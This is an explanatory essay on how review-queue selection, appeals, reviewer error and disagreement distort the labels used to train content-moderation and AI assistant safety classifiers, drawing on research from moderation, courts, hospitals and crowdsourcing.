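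For AI assistants, the choice of cases depends even more on classifiers. On a social network, other users can report a post that the software missed, but nobody else sees a private conversation with an assistant. A user who obtained dangerous instructions won't report them. A novelist whom the assistant wrongly refused may click a thumbs-down button, but she will more likely rephrase her question or give up. Most of the evidence below comes from social networks, hospitals and courts, and the problem it describes may be worse for assistants.

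### Selective labels

When only the cases chosen for review receive a verdict, researchers say the data has selective labels. Let *X* be the features of a case that are available to the model, *Y* the verdict a reviewer would give (1 for "violates", 0 for "allowed") and *S* whether the case is selected (1 if a reviewer sees it, 0 if not). A company wants its model to learn P(*Y* = 1 | *X*), the share of all cases with features *X* that violate the policy. But verdicts exist only where *S* = 1, so training on them estimates P(*Y* = 1 | *X*, *S* = 1), the share of *reviewed* cases with those features that violate it.

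*Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) makes the same distinction for bail. A court finds out whether a defendant would reoffend on release only if a judge releases them. A model trained on released defendants therefore estimates risk among the people judges thought safe to release, rather than among defendants in general.

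The way cases are selected for review does no harm if it depends only on features available to the model, every kind of case has some chance of review, and the model is flexible enough to fit the true boundary. With enough verdicts, the model then learns the right rule even if reviewers see some kinds of case far more often than others. Any one of these conditions can fail while the others hold.

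Which messages get reported can depend on information the model doesn't have. Suppose 1,000 messages each consist of the words "see you at school tomorrow", and the model receives only the text. 100 of them are threats, which is obvious from what the sender wrote the week before. The recipients know this history, and they report 60 of the threats and 40 of the 900 harmless messages. Reviewers look up the history and judge all 100 reports correctly. The true violation rate is 10%, but the rate among reviewed messages is 60%. A model that learns the 60% rate and removes any message more likely than not to violate the policy would remove all 1,000, 900 of them wrongly.

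Rambachan and Roth (2020), in *Bias In, Bias Out?*, prove a general version of this, using police searches. Officers choose whom to search partly based on behavior that the records leave out. A model trained on the results of searches therefore overestimates how many people in the wider population carry contraband. The overestimate shrinks for a group that the police search more indiscriminately, and it vanishes if they search everyone in it. Likewise, if recipients reported all 1,000 messages, the verdicts would show the correct 10%.

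If posts that score below 0.3 never reach a reviewer, the model has to extrapolate to them from posts that scored higher. The reviewers' verdicts contain no evidence of whether it does so correctly.

De-Arteaga and colleagues show how easily a developer could miss such an error. They used 83,311 referrals to a child maltreatment hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where call workers decide which referrals to investigate. The data record whether a child was later placed outside the home, but only for investigated referrals. In a partly simulated version of the data, workers confidently and correctly screened out many referrals. A model trained only on investigated referrals did badly on those screened out, and testing it only on investigated referrals did not reveal this. The problem hardly appeared in the real data, probably because workers screened out few referrals with such confidence.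 Still, a moderation classifier could score well on every new batch from its review queue and be badly wrong about posts that never enter it.

The researchers propose trusting experts where they are consistent. If call workers nearly always screen out a certain kind of report, the developer adds those reports to the training data as negatives. This is less convincing for a review queue, because software usually decides which posts nobody needs to look at. Adding its decisions to the training data would only teach the next model to repeat them.

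A classifier that is too simple can become too lenient even when every verdict it learns from is correct and nothing about how the cases were selected is hidden. Suppose a policy allows more detail in fiction, so that a story violates it at severity 7 and any other request at severity 5. A small classifier that can't recognise fiction has to use one cut-off for both. If stories make up nine in ten reviewed cases but only one in twenty of all requests, and severity is evenly spread, the cut-off that makes the fewest errors is 7 in the queue and 5 across all requests. A classifier trained on the queue will therefore let through too many requests that aren't stories. Large models can usually learn to treat stories differently, so this mostly affects the small, cheap models that companies use for screening.

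Some developers avoid gaps in the data by counting every unreviewed case as allowed, which creates an error of its own. Chang and Wiens (2024), in *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels*, study the medical equivalent, where researchers record patients who never had a test as healthy. If selection depends only on *X*, the recorded rate of violation is the true rate multiplied by the rate of review:

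P(recorded violation | *X*) = P(*Y* = 1 | *X*) × P(*S* = 1 | *X*)

Suppose 40% of suspicious posts in each of two languages are harassment. If reviewers see half of the suspicious posts in English but only 5% in the other language, because few of them can read it, they will record harassment in 20% of the suspicious English posts and 2% of the others. The model would learn that suspicious posts in the second language are almost always fine.

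Training only on reviewed cases avoids this, as Chang and Wiens point out, and it gives the right answer in the long run if the model's inputs include everything that selection depends on. But they also warn that sharp rules about whom to test leave gaps in the data, and a fixed review threshold is such a rule.

### What appeals reveal

User reports can make a model too strict, as the school messages showed, while appeals can make it too lenient. Suppose a system removes 1,000 posts, 200 of them wrongly, and leaves up 300 posts that violate the policy. Users appeal 30% of the wrong removals but only 5% of the correct ones, since most users whose posts were correctly removed know they broke the rules.

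| | Posts | Reach reviewers through appeals |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongly removed | 200 | 60 |
| Rightly removed | 800 | 40 |
| Violations left up | 300 | 0 |

Reviewers who never make a mistake would see 100 appeals and overturn 60 of them. A manager who reads that 60% as the system's error rate would conclude that the system is far too strict, when only 20% of its removals were wrong. The reviewers see none of the 300 violations that stayed up, which outnumber the wrongful removals. A model trained on the appeals would become more lenient, even though the system is already too lenient more often than it is too strict.

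Acting on these verdicts could also make the system look better while it makes more errors. Say the company loosens its rule so that 300 of the removed posts would now stay up, 100 it had removed wrongly and 200 it had removed rightly. Wrongful removals fall to 100, but missed violations rise to 500, so total errors rise from 500 to 600. At the same appeal rates, reviewers now receive 30 justified appeals and 30 unjustified ones. The overturn rate, which is the only measure that comes from the appeals queue, therefore improves from 60% to 50%.

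The gap between the two appeal rates, 30% and 5%, distorts the overturn rate. If users appealed equally often whether or not they had broken the rules, the overturn rate would be the correct 20%. A company that knew both appeal rates could reweight the verdicts to calculate the true figure, but to learn those rates it would have to check a random sample of uncontested removals. The same caution applies to other counts of reversals, such as how often Reddit moderators undo automated removals.

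Reweighting appeals cannot recover the 300 missed violations, because none of them is in the queue. User reports would bring in some of them. But if a company simply pools the verdicts from reports and appeals, the balance between the two depends on how many people report and how many appeal, and there is no reason to expect it to match the balance of errors.

### Reviewing cases in order to learn from them

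A company can also choose some cases in order to learn from the reviewers' verdicts. Meta built a system that does this with a bandit algorithm, which divides reviews between posts it predicts are harmful and posts whose verdicts would reduce the uncertainty in its predictions.

*Bandits for Online Calibration* (Avadhanula, Abdul Baki and colleagues, 2022) describes Meta's many risk models, each of which scored posts for one type of violation. Some were classifiers trained on past verdicts, and others were simple rules that looked for certain phrases. Their scores weren't comparable, since 0.8 from one model might mean a higher risk than 0.8 from another. Meta had earlier given each type of violation a fixed share of reviewers' time, then switched to a single model that ranked everything. The single model was more accurate overall but less precise on particular types of violation, and it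 explored new types too little.

The bandit keeps the separate risk models and learns how far to trust each one. It multiplies a risk model's score *x* by a factor β, estimated from recent verdicts, to predict how severe reviewers will find the post. (There is a different β for each range of scores.) The difficulty is again selective labels, because Meta finds out a post's true severity only if somebody reviews it. The system therefore adds a margin for uncertainty, *u*, and takes the highest result among all the risk models:

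predicted severity = max over *i* of (β*ᵢ* + *uᵢ*) × *xᵢ*

The margin is wide for a risk model with few verdicts and shrinks as more arrive. Suppose an established model has a factor of 2.0 and a margin of 0.1, while a new one has a factor of 1.5 and a margin of 1.0. If each gives a post a score of 0.8, the predicted severity is 1.68 for the established model's post and 2.0 for the new model's, so the new model's post ranks higher. After a few hundred verdicts, the new model's factor might settle at 1.4 with a margin of 0.1. A post it scores at 0.8 would then have a predicted severity of 1.2 and rank below the established model's post.

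This makes new detectors quick to try. After the final of the European football championship in 2021, users aimed racist abuse at Black players with emojis that are harmless elsewhere. Meta built a simple risk model that looked for those emojis in discussions of football, and the bandit could estimate the model's reliability from the verdicts. The system updates its estimates every five minutes and gives less weight to older verdicts, so it can also stop relying on a detector once a trend has passed.

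The ranking depends partly on predicted severity. Meta measures success by integrity value, which is severity multiplied by the sum of predicted future views and a constant. The constant keeps very severe posts with small audiences from ranking last. Posts whose integrity value is changing fastest go first in the queue, so a post moves up when it begins to spread.

Between 9 and 20 August 2021, Meta compared the bandit with the older system, a single ranking model. Reviewers handled 963,908 jobs chosen by the bandit and 1,184,526 chosen by the older system. With the same reviewer capacity, the bandit raised integrity value by 13% (95% confidence interval 0.9% to 25.2%), so the improvement is probably real but could be anything from trivial to very large. Avadhanula and colleagues estimate that the older system would have needed about 780,000 more hours of review a year to match it. They left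 out the Dari, Pashto and Urdu markets, which Meta withdrew midway because of world events (Kabul fell to the Taliban during the test). Content was probably changing fastest in these markets, and the bandit was designed for fast-changing content.

The bandit reduces the problem of selective labels but doesn't eliminate it. It ranks only posts that the risk models have flagged, so reviewers don't see violations that all the models miss. Its measure of success also places no value on finding that a post is harmless, because such a post has a severity of zero and therefore an integrity value of zero. This is true even if the verdict would correct a mistake that the software makes repeatedly.

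Lykouris and Weng similarly object that a margin for uncertainty helps the system decide whether a post is worth reviewing for its own sake, but ignores how the verdict would improve decisions about later posts. Suppose the software estimates, from three verdicts, that a new slang term is harmless. Each post containing the term reaches few people, so even on a pessimistic estimate of the harm, no single post is worth a reviewer's time. But if the software's estimate is wrong, it will misjudge every post with that term for months. Lykouris and Weng propose a separate queue for posts whose verdicts would most improve future decisions. Reviewers take posts from this queue first, but it holds only one at a time to avoid using up their hours.

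They also argue that the usual pair of thresholds picks the wrong cases. In an invented example, each post has a number for its true effect, positive if it is harmful and negative if removing it would be a loss. Half of all petty quarrels are at +0.1 and half at −0.1. Their average is zero, which is on the borderline, so a two-threshold system sends them to reviewers. Among advertisements for medicines, 80% are legitimate, at −1, and 20% are dangerous, at +2. Their average is −0.4, so the software may leave them all up without review. But review can improve the outcome by at most 0.05 per quarrel on average, compared with 0.4 per advertisement. Reviewing the advertisements is therefore more useful, even though their average is further from the borderline.

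Fixed thresholds also don't adjust for how busy reviewers are, and waiting times can change abruptly. In one of the QUEST simulations, moving a single queue to a different office raised the share of time reviewers were busy from 96.4% to 99.6%, and the average time to a decision from 189 seconds to 1,343. Lykouris and Weng propose adding a post to the queue only if the loss that a review could prevent outweighs the delay it would cause, which the system estimates from the number of similar posts already waiting. They prove that losses under this rule grow roughly with the square root of how long posts stay in view, and that no fixed procedure can do fundamentally better. Relying only on software or only on people can produce losses that grow in direct proportion to that time.

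These results come from theory and simulations, and they assume that reviewers always see a post's true effect. The proposal would probably use reviewers' time better, but it would also affect policy. Reviewers would see a wide range of posts in a quiet week but only those with the most at stake in the week of an election, so a model retrained on the election week's verdicts would learn little about ordinary quarrels.

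### Disputed cases as a basis for rules

Courts in Britain and the United States have made rules from individual cases for centuries, and legal scholars have debated whether those cases are a good basis for rules. Priest and Klein started much of the modern debate in *The Selection of Disputes for Litigation* (1984) by arguing that the cases that go to trial are not a random sample of disputes.

Klerman and Lee (2025), in *The Selection of Disputes at Forty*, explain the reasoning. Picture each dispute as a point on a line, with the legal standard as a cut-off. Each side estimates where its dispute lies and makes some error. The two sides settle unless the plaintiff is much more hopeful than the defendant. More precisely, they go to trial if

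*Pₚ* − *P_d* > (*C* − *S*) / *J*

where *Pₚ* and *P_d* are the plaintiff's and the defendant's estimates of the chance that the plaintiff will win, *C* is the combined cost of a trial, *S* is the combined cost of settling and *J* is the amount of damages. If the plaintiff thinks the case lies exactly on the standard and the defendant places it one standard deviation lower, their estimates are 50% and 16%, a gap of 34 percentage points. If the plaintiff places it two standard deviations below the standard and the defendant places it three below, the estimates are 2.2% and 0.1%. They disagree about the facts just as much, but now they have almost nothing to fight over. Trials therefore cluster around the cut-off.

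The claim that selection matters has held up well. When experts read the files of medical malpractice claims, they found that 10% of claims involving a real medical error had gone to trial, compared with 23% of the others. For a time in the thirteenth century, judges took jury verdicts even in private prosecutions that the parties had already settled. Juries found the defendant guilty in 82% of the contested cases and 37% of the settled ones. There are exceptions, such as a study of lawsuits in New York City that found little or no selection.

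Priest and Klein's better-known prediction, that under certain conditions plaintiffs will win about half of all trials, has held up much less well. The malpractice trials leaned towards weak claims and the medieval ones towards strong claims. A company therefore can't assume that the contested cases in its review queue fall evenly on both sides of the line. The balance depends on who has a reason to contest, so the company has to measure it.

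Schauer (2006), in *Do Cases Make Bad Law?*, argues that a judge who makes a rule while deciding a case tends to treat that case as typical because it is vivid and in front of them, and also feels pressure to reach the right result for the people involved. In *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), an Alabama official used a libel suit against a newspaper in a dispute over civil rights. The US Supreme Court responded with a rule so protective of the press that forty years later no other country had adopted it. Schauer argues that the same judges would almost certainly have written a different rule if they had been asked for one on libel in the abstract, though he does not claim that the rule they wrote was wrong.

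Schauer adds that a rule that is right 99% of the time can look bad to people who see only the other 1%, so they keep changing it even though it works. Mistaken rules can last a long time. Once a court has clearly settled a question, even badly, people on the losing side stop bringing cases, and judges get few chances to correct the error. Similarly, when a model becomes confident about some type of post, those posts leave the band of uncertain scores and stop reaching reviewers, even if the model is wrong.

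Schauer's suggestions include waiting until many cases have come in, deciding the early ones narrowly, and leaving rules to bodies that can survey the whole field. Schauer concedes that single cases can sway legislatures too, since they often pass laws in response to one shocking crime. A reply, *Judges as Rulemakers*, accepts that the risks are real but suggests that Schauer may judge the common law too harshly overall.

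In *The Evolution of Common Law*, Gennaioli and Shleifer (2007) argue that law made by judges, case by case, improves on average even when judges pursue personal agendas. Their example is an unleashed dog that bites a man. The dog's aggressiveness, *a*, and the density of people nearby, *d*, each run from 0 to 1, and ideally the owner is liable when *a* + *d* is at least 1. The first judge considers only the dog and makes owners liable if *a* is at least 0.5. If all combinations of *a* and *d* are equally common, this rule gives the wrong answer in a quarter of cases. For example, the owner of a fierce dog in an empty forest is liable, but the owner of a fairly gentle one in a playground is not.

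A later judge can't discard the precedent but can distinguish a new case from it by adding to the rule a fact that the first judge ignored. Suppose the judge rules that owners of gentle dogs are liable where density is at least 0.75, and owners of fierce dogs where it is at least 0.25. The rule is now wrong in only an eighth of cases. A biased judge who always sides with owners could instead set both density limits at 1, so that practically no owner is liable and the rule is wrong in half of all cases. But the first judge may have been just as biased in the other direction. Over many judges the biases tend to cancel out, while the extra fact makes the law more precise.

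The benefit depends on judges adding facts to the rule. When they only replace one another's rules, Gennaioli and Shleifer find that the law becomes volatile and does not converge on a good rule. Even with distinguishing, they consider the conditions for a fully efficient rule implausibly strict. The comparison suggests that reviewers' revisions deserve more trust when they make a rule depend on new facts. Meta's exception for news outlets that report a call to violence makes its policy depend on who is speaking and why, much as the second judge makes liability depend on where the dog was. Moving the cut-off from 6 to 7 on the severity scale adds no such information.

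Gennaioli and Shleifer also assume that judges know what the full range of cases looks like, which Schauer denies. Even the biased judges in their model weigh a rule by the errors it would cause across all encounters between dogs and people. Reviewers usually know only their queue. A hard case may well show them that a policy overlooks a relevant fact, such as whether a request is for a novel. But they can't tell from the queue how often people make that request honestly, which they would need to know to decide where to set the limit.

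## Disagreement and error among reviewers

A model could learn the wrong rule even from a queue that perfectly represented all cases if reviewers judged them wrongly. Label noise is the difference between the verdicts reviewers record and the ones the policy calls for. It is random if the errors cancel out and systematic if they tend in one direction. Random errors mostly waste data, but systematic errors can change the rule a model learns, even when the great majority of verdicts are right.

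### How often moderators disagree

Some Reddit communities publish a log of everything their volunteer moderators do. *The Gray Area* (Alipour, Phadke and colleagues, 2026) analysed five years of these logs from 24 communities, covering 4.3 million decisions to approve or remove a post or comment. People made 56% of the decisions and bots made the rest. A case counts as disputed if at least two moderators, human or automated, took opposite actions on it.

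Disputed cases account for 13.5% of all actions. Alipour and colleagues describe this as one case in seven, but every disputed case includes at least two actions, so the share of cases can't be much above 8%.

About 46% of the actions in disputes were in cases involving a bot. When a bot acted first and a person acted last, 93% of the time the bot had removed something that a person then restored. Many of these removals were crude. One bot took down a comment containing the word "entrenched" because the letters "tren" matched a filter for transgender topics.

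The study also reports that 87% of disputes began with a bot and ended with a person, which is hard to reconcile with the 46%. Both figures can be right only if the average dispute among people involved about fourteen times as many actions as the average dispute with a bot. Alipour and colleagues do not explain the discrepancy, so the bots' exact share of disputes is uncertain, though the direction of their mistakes is clear.

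When one human moderator reversed another, the one who made the reversal had been a moderator for an average of 51 days longer (95% confidence interval 37 to 65 days). Alipour and colleagues interpret this as experts correcting less experienced colleagues. But they treat the last action in each case as the correct one, so a senior moderator who overrules a junior is right by definition. Senior moderators may instead feel freer to overrule people. Fifty-one days is also a small gap for a group in which some had been moderating since 2012.

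Disputes among people seem to concern harder cases. Trolling, where moderators have to guess at intent, made up almost 10% of disputed cases with a usable reason and 5% of undisputed ones. Rules on formatting caused few disputes. The language model Llama 70B, given a community's rules and the comment, scored an F1 of 0.61 on undisputed human decisions, 0.59 where people had corrected a bot, and 0.51, about as well as guessing, where people had disagreed with each other. Today's models are much stronger, and this one wasn't given the surrounding conversation, so the scores are weak evidence of what AI can do now. But the gap between them suggests that most reversals of bots correct clear mistakes, while people disagree with each other about cases that are unclear from the text.

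All 24 communities chose to publish their logs, most are political or controversial, and the data stop at the end of November 2022. The logs also miss a lot of potential disagreement because often no second moderator looks at the case. *The Disagreement Deconvolution* (Gordon, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) cites a study in which expert moderators of one popular community disagreed on 29% of removed posts. There seem to be no comparable published figures for reviewers of AI assistant conversations, but they also have to guess at intent whenever somebody claims to be writing a novel.

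### How errors move the boundary

The effect of reviewers' errors on a trained model depends more on their direction than on their number. Let η(*x*) be the share of cases with features *x* that actually violate the policy. Let *a* be the share of violations that reviewers pass, and *b* the share of allowed cases that they mark as violations.

A recorded violation can arise in two ways. Either the case violates the policy and the reviewer catches it, which has probability (1 − *a*)η(*x*), or the case is allowed and the reviewer marks it as a violation anyway, which has probability *b*(1 − η(*x*)). The recorded rate of violation is the sum:

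(1 − *a*)η(*x*) + *b*(1 − η(*x*)) = (1 − *a* − *b*)η(*x*) + *b*

Im and Grigas (2023), in *Binary Classification with Instance and Label Dependent Label Noise*, derive the same formula and let both error rates vary from case to case.

With enough verdicts, a model learns the recorded rate. If it blocks whatever reviewers would more likely than not mark as a violation, its boundary lies where the recorded rate is one half. Setting the formula equal to ½ and solving for η gives

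η = (½ − *b*) / (1 − *a* − *b*)

as long as *a* + *b* is less than 1. If *a* = *b*, this becomes (½ − *a*) / (1 − 2*a*), which is exactly ½, so the boundary stays where it was. If *a* = 0.25 and *b* = 0.05, it becomes 0.45 / 0.70, or about 0.64. The model now allows a type of case unless at least 64% of such cases are violations, which is a more lenient policy. In general the boundary moves by (*a* − *b*) / 2(1 − *a* − *b*), so it becomes stricter if *b* is larger than *a*.

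Suppose 1,000 requests look alike to the model and 600 of them violate the policy. With the error rates above, reviewers pass 150 of the 600 and wrongly flag 20 of the other 400. They record 470 violations, so the model allows all 1,000 requests, even though the reviewers were right 83% of the time. If they had made 170 errors at a rate of 17% on violating and non-violating requests alike, they would have recorded 566 violations and the model would have kept blocking them.

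If the share of cases that violate the policy rises steadily from none at severity 4 to all at severity 8, the boundary moves from severity 6 to about 6.6.

A company that knows *a* and *b* can undo this kind of shift. With the rates in the example, a case on the true boundary has a recorded rate of 0.40, so the company could lower the model's threshold from 0.5 to 0.4. Finding *a* and *b* is difficult because it takes a set of cases with verdicts that the company has good reason to trust.

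Errors that are equally likely on every case do much less harm. Diochnos (2026), in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, explains that they preserve the order of the candidate rules, so the right rule still fits the verdicts best on average. However, if reviewers get a share *r* of verdicts wrong, its lead over the alternatives shrinks to 1 − 2*r* of its original size. Raising *r* from 10% to 30% halves the lead, so it takes roughly four times as many verdicts to be equally sure of it.

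### Errors that cluster in certain cases

Real errors are rarely spread evenly. According to *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions* (2026), people are more likely to mislabel hard or ambiguous examples, a pattern that simpler models of noise leave out.

Clustering does not move the boundary by itself. If reviewers are wrong about a share *r*(*x*) of cases with features *x*, whether those cases are violations or not, then

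recorded rate − ½ = (1 − 2*r*(*x*)) × (η(*x*) − ½)

The more common verdict on a case *x* is the right one whenever the reviewers' error rate, *r*(*x*), is below one half. This holds even if reviewers are wrong 5% of the time on easy cases and 40% on hard ones. Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan (2016) prove in *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* that a model can learn the correct boundary from such verdicts if it has enough of them.

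Clustered errors do damage when they also lean one way, and near the boundary a slight lean is enough. Suppose 55% of cases of a certain type are violations. If reviewers never flag an allowed case but miss a little over 9% of the violations, "allowed" becomes the more common verdict. If 95% were violations, reviewers would have to miss more than 47% of them to have the same effect. Reviewers who give users the benefit of the doubt will make most of their errors on borderline cases, where the fewest errors are needed to change the rule.

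Errors can also cluster in a dialect or topic. Suppose 4% of posts are in a dialect whose friendly insults sound like threats to outsiders. All of these posts are harmless, but reviewers mark 55% of them as violations. Only 2.2% of all verdicts are wrong, yet a model that recognises the dialect will block every post in it. If the same number of errors had been spread evenly across all posts, almost all verdicts on the dialect would have been "allowed". Honest reviewers who share a misunderstanding can therefore have the same effect as a deliberate attacker. Diochnos proves that an attacker can reverse what a model learns about part of the data by changing slightly more than half of the labels there and leaving the rest alone.

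The Reddit logs contain a mild real example. In political communities, bots removed comments containing words such as "idiot", including one from a user who was scrolling through comments "like an idiot". Human moderators rarely reversed these removals, so most of them count as undisputed. A model trained on the logs could learn that calling oneself an idiot breaks these communities' rules.

More data doesn't remove such errors. Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues (2024), in *Label Noise*, measure how much the recorded verdicts reveal about a type of case by the ratio

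(recorded rate − ½) / (η(*x*) − ½)

and count it as zero if the two rates fall on opposite sides of one half. Where the ratio is small but positive, the right answer eventually emerges from enough verdicts. Where it is zero, the wrong verdict is the more common one, and further verdicts only make the model surer of it.

If such cases make up a share ε of the total, no method that learns only from these verdicts can guarantee an error rate less than ε/2 above the best possible. For a share of 4%, like the dialect's, no method can guarantee less than 2 percentage points of extra error, however many verdicts it learns from. A model that follows the verdicts and blocks every post in the dialect has 4 points of extra error. Zhu and colleagues also prove that only balanced errors, which are equally common on violations and allowed cases and always have a rate below one half, leave the boundary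 in place whatever the true rates are.

The same theory explains why models often perform well despite being trained on very messy labels. In one collection of photographs, people had mislabelled 40% of the images. But Zhu and colleagues estimate that the errors changed the most likely label for at most 4% of the images, and a simple classifier trained on the bad labels was still almost 96% accurate. Unlike people who mistake a cat for a dog, who are usually in the minority, reviewers who think that a fictional frame excuses a request may be in the majority.

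A company cannot find reviewers' errors just by studying their verdicts more closely. *MIND* (2026) explains that nobody can work out error rates that vary from case to case from the data without further assumptions. The same set of verdicts, with a recorded violation rate of 47%, could mean that 60% of the cases are violations and lenient reviewers miss some of them, or that 47% are violations and reviewers never err.

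### Combining several verdicts

Taking the majority verdict of several reviewers reduces error on cases that most reviewers judge correctly, but increases it on cases that most misread. If reviewers err independently and each is right 80% of the time, a panel of three reaches the right verdict 90% of the time and a panel of five 94%. If each has a 40% chance of being right, a panel of three is right 35% of the time and a panel of eleven 25%.

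Majority voting also gives a careless reviewer as much say as a careful one. In 1979, Dawid and Skene proposed a way to estimate each reviewer's accuracy without knowing the right answers. Gao and Zhou (2013), in *Minimax Optimal Convergence Rates for Estimating Ground Truth from Crowdsourced Labels*, analyse a simple version in which each reviewer is equally accurate on violations and allowed cases, and the two are assumed to be equally likely before review.

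Suppose Ana, Ben and Carl all judge the same 100 cases. They agree on 47. Ben disagrees with the other two on 21, Carl on another 21 and Ana on 11. The method then works like this:

1. Take the majority verdicts as a first guess.
2. Score each reviewer against that guess. Ana matches it on 89 cases, Ben and Carl on 79 each.
3. Use the scores to work out how likely each verdict is to be right. A reviewer with accuracy *p* multiplies the odds in favour of their verdict by *p* / (1 − *p*), which is about 8.1 for Ana and 3.8 for each of the others. When Ana stands alone, the odds for Ben and Carl are 3.8 × 3.8 to 8.1, which is a probability of 64%.
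4. Score the reviewers again, giving them partial credit according to these probabilities. Ana's accuracy is now 88%, and Ben's and Carl's is 75%.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the numbers stop changing.

| Who disagrees | Cases | Chance the majority is right, first round | Chance once the numbers settle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 47 | 99% | 99% |
| Ben | 21 | 89% | 95% |
| Carl | 21 | 89% | 95% |
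| Ana | 11 | 64% | 22% |

The estimates settle at 95% for Ana and 70% for each of the others, so the method reverses the majority decision in the 11 cases where Ben and Carl outvote Ana. It works because Ben and Carl each agree with Ana on 68 cases but with each other on only 58. If they were as accurate as the first round implied, they would agree with each other more often.

*Identify ambiguous tasks combining crowdsourced labels by weighting Areas Under the Margin* (2022) describes the full method, which estimates how common each label is and a table of error rates for each reviewer. *SkillAggregation* (2024) gives a version for yes-or-no verdicts with two accuracy rates per reviewer, one for cases where the true answer is yes and one for cases where it is no. Having both rates matters for policy because they can distinguish a lenient reviewer from a careless one.

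Gao and Zhou compare the Dawid–Skene method with majority voting. The method does far better when most reviewers are guessing. If ten reviewers out of a hundred are always right and the other ninety toss a coin, the majority is still wrong about 15% of the time. The Dawid–Skene method can pick out the ten because they always agree with one another.

When reviewers have different specialities, majority voting can do better than weighting votes by each reviewer's estimated reliability. In Gao and Zhou's example, half the reviewers are good at a common type of case, the other half are good at a rare type, and everyone guesses outside their speciality. The weighted method gives more weight to the reviewers who are good at the common cases, then follows them on the rare ones too. A company with a few reviewers who speak a dialect could end up ignoring them on the posts they understand best.

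Neither approach can detect a mistake that most reviewers share. Suppose Ana and Ben believe that a fictional frame excuses any request, while Carl reads the rule correctly. All three judge 80 ordinary requests correctly, but Ana and Ben allow 20 requests framed as fiction that violate the policy. Majority voting allows those 20 by two votes to one.

The Dawid–Skene method assigns even higher confidence to the wrong answer. It estimates that Ana and Ben are always right and that Carl, the only reviewer who understands the rule, is right 80% of the time. Gao and Zhou cap such estimates below 100% because an estimate that reaches 100% can never change. With Ana's and Ben's accuracy capped at 99%, the odds in favour of allowing each fictional request are about 2,450 to 1.

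The method goes wrong because it assumes that reviewers err independently once the true answer is fixed. Colleagues with the same training often don't, and a suggested answer on the screen can lead them to share another error. More fundamentally, the verdicts show which reviewers agree but can't establish that agreement means truth, because swapping "violates" and "allowed" throughout the estimated answers and changing each accuracy *p* to 1 − *p* fits the verdicts equally well. Gao and Zhou choose between the two solutions by assuming that reviewers are right more often than not on average.

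Many cases receive only one verdict, so there is nothing to combine. In *Confident Learning*, Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang (2019) offer a way to look for errors in such data. They train a model on some of the verdicts and use it to predict the rest, so that it never predicts the verdict on a case it was trained on. For each label, they average the probability the model gives that label across the cases that carry it. If the average for "violates" is 0.7 and the model gives "violates" a probability of 0.85 for a case that a reviewer marked "allowed", the method counts that case as a probable error. It then estimates how common each kind of error is, removes the suspect cases and trains the model again. The method has found real mistakes even in image collections that researchers had presumed to be free of them.

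Confident learning assumes that labeling errors depend only on a case's true label. That is reasonable when people sometimes label photographs of leopards as jaguars, but not when reviewers share a misreading of one topic. If reviewers wrongly allow 80% of violating requests that have a fictional frame, the model will learn that such requests are usually fine. The method may then flag the 20% that reviewers judged correctly as errors and delete them, which would complete the change in the rule.

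An earlier proposal was to trust child welfare workers where they are consistent. *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues, 2021) extends it to cases that only one expert has judged. The researchers train a model to predict the experts' decisions, then estimate how much each expert's past decisions influence a given prediction. They treat the experts as consistent only if the prediction rests on many of them, rather than one or two. This could help a company notice that a single reviewer has in effect set the rule for a topic. But the researchers warn that consistent experts may share a mistaken belief or a bias, and that the observed data alone can't rule this out.

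### Disagreement as information

Some researchers object to the assumption that every case has a right verdict. They argue that many disputes among reviewers are about values, and that a company that treats these disputes as noise discards the information it most needs. *We Need to Consider Disagreement in Evaluation* (2021) traces disagreement to the labellers, the material they label and the context, and calls the aim of minimising it "a gross oversimplification".

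To separate lasting differences of opinion from slips, Gordon and colleagues looked at people who had labelled the same item twice. If a person departs from their usual answer with probability *p*, their two answers will differ with probability *r* = 2*p*(1 − *p*), which gives *p* = (1 − √(1 − 2*r*)) / 2. Among the comments that 55% to 60% of people had called toxic, 29% of repeat answers differed from the first, so *p* is about 18%. By the researchers' formula, a 60–40 split then corresponds to a split of about 65–35 in settled opinions, so most of the disagreement would remain even if nobody slipped.

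The researchers then scored models against each person's settled opinion, rather than against one majority label per comment. On a collection of 1.8 million online comments, a toxicity model's ROC AUC fell from 0.97 to 0.73. ROC AUC is the chance that the model ranks a toxic comment above a non-toxic one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Even an imaginary model that always predicted the majority label would score only 0.73, and it would miss half of the individual judgments that a comment was toxic. The highest possible accuracy was 63% for judging the credibility of news articles and 99.7% for working out which meaning of a word a sentence uses.

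These results show that no single verdict on a contested comment can satisfy everyone, however good the model. They are less informative about trained reviewers, who have a written policy and can misapply it. Gordon and colleagues' method removes only errors that a person would not repeat. A reviewer who consistently misreads the exception for fiction gives the same answer twice and so appears to hold a settled opinion. To tell a persistent mistake from a difference in values, somebody has to ask the reviewer for reasons and compare them with the policy.

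*Principled Evaluation with Human Labels* (Resnick, Kong and colleagues, 2021) recommends scoring a model against one reviewer at a time and averaging the scores, unless two conditions hold. Each case must have a right answer that doesn't depend on who judges it, and an error must be equally bad whether the case is obvious or borderline. Suppose 90% of reviewers would flag one comment and 60% would flag another. A model scored against the majority label loses one point for missing either comment. When it is scored against individual reviewers, missing the first comment lowers its expected score from 0.9 to 0.1, four times the drop from missing the second, which lowers it from 0.6 to 0.4.

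If the answer to both questions is yes, Resnick and colleagues advise checking the model against the true answers. They prove that when these are unavailable, a panel of reviewers is not a safe substitute, whatever its size. For example, a panel of three can rank two models in the wrong order when a single reviewer would rank them correctly.

They also propose a plainer way to report how good a model is, called rater equivalence, which is the smallest number of human reviewers whose combined judgment matches the model's. On a contested task, a model with 80% accuracy could be doing better than any single reviewer would, even though the figure may sound poor.

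A company with a detailed policy can partly choose how to interpret disagreement among its reviewers. It can hold that the policy settles whether a post is "dehumanizing", in which case a split shows only that the post is hard to judge. Or it can treat the policy as general guidance, so that a post is somewhat dehumanizing if 60% of reviewers call it that, and very dehumanizing if 90% do. The first view requires someone with the authority to give the right answer. Without such a person, a majority vote decides a question of values, and the result depends on who happens to be on the staff.

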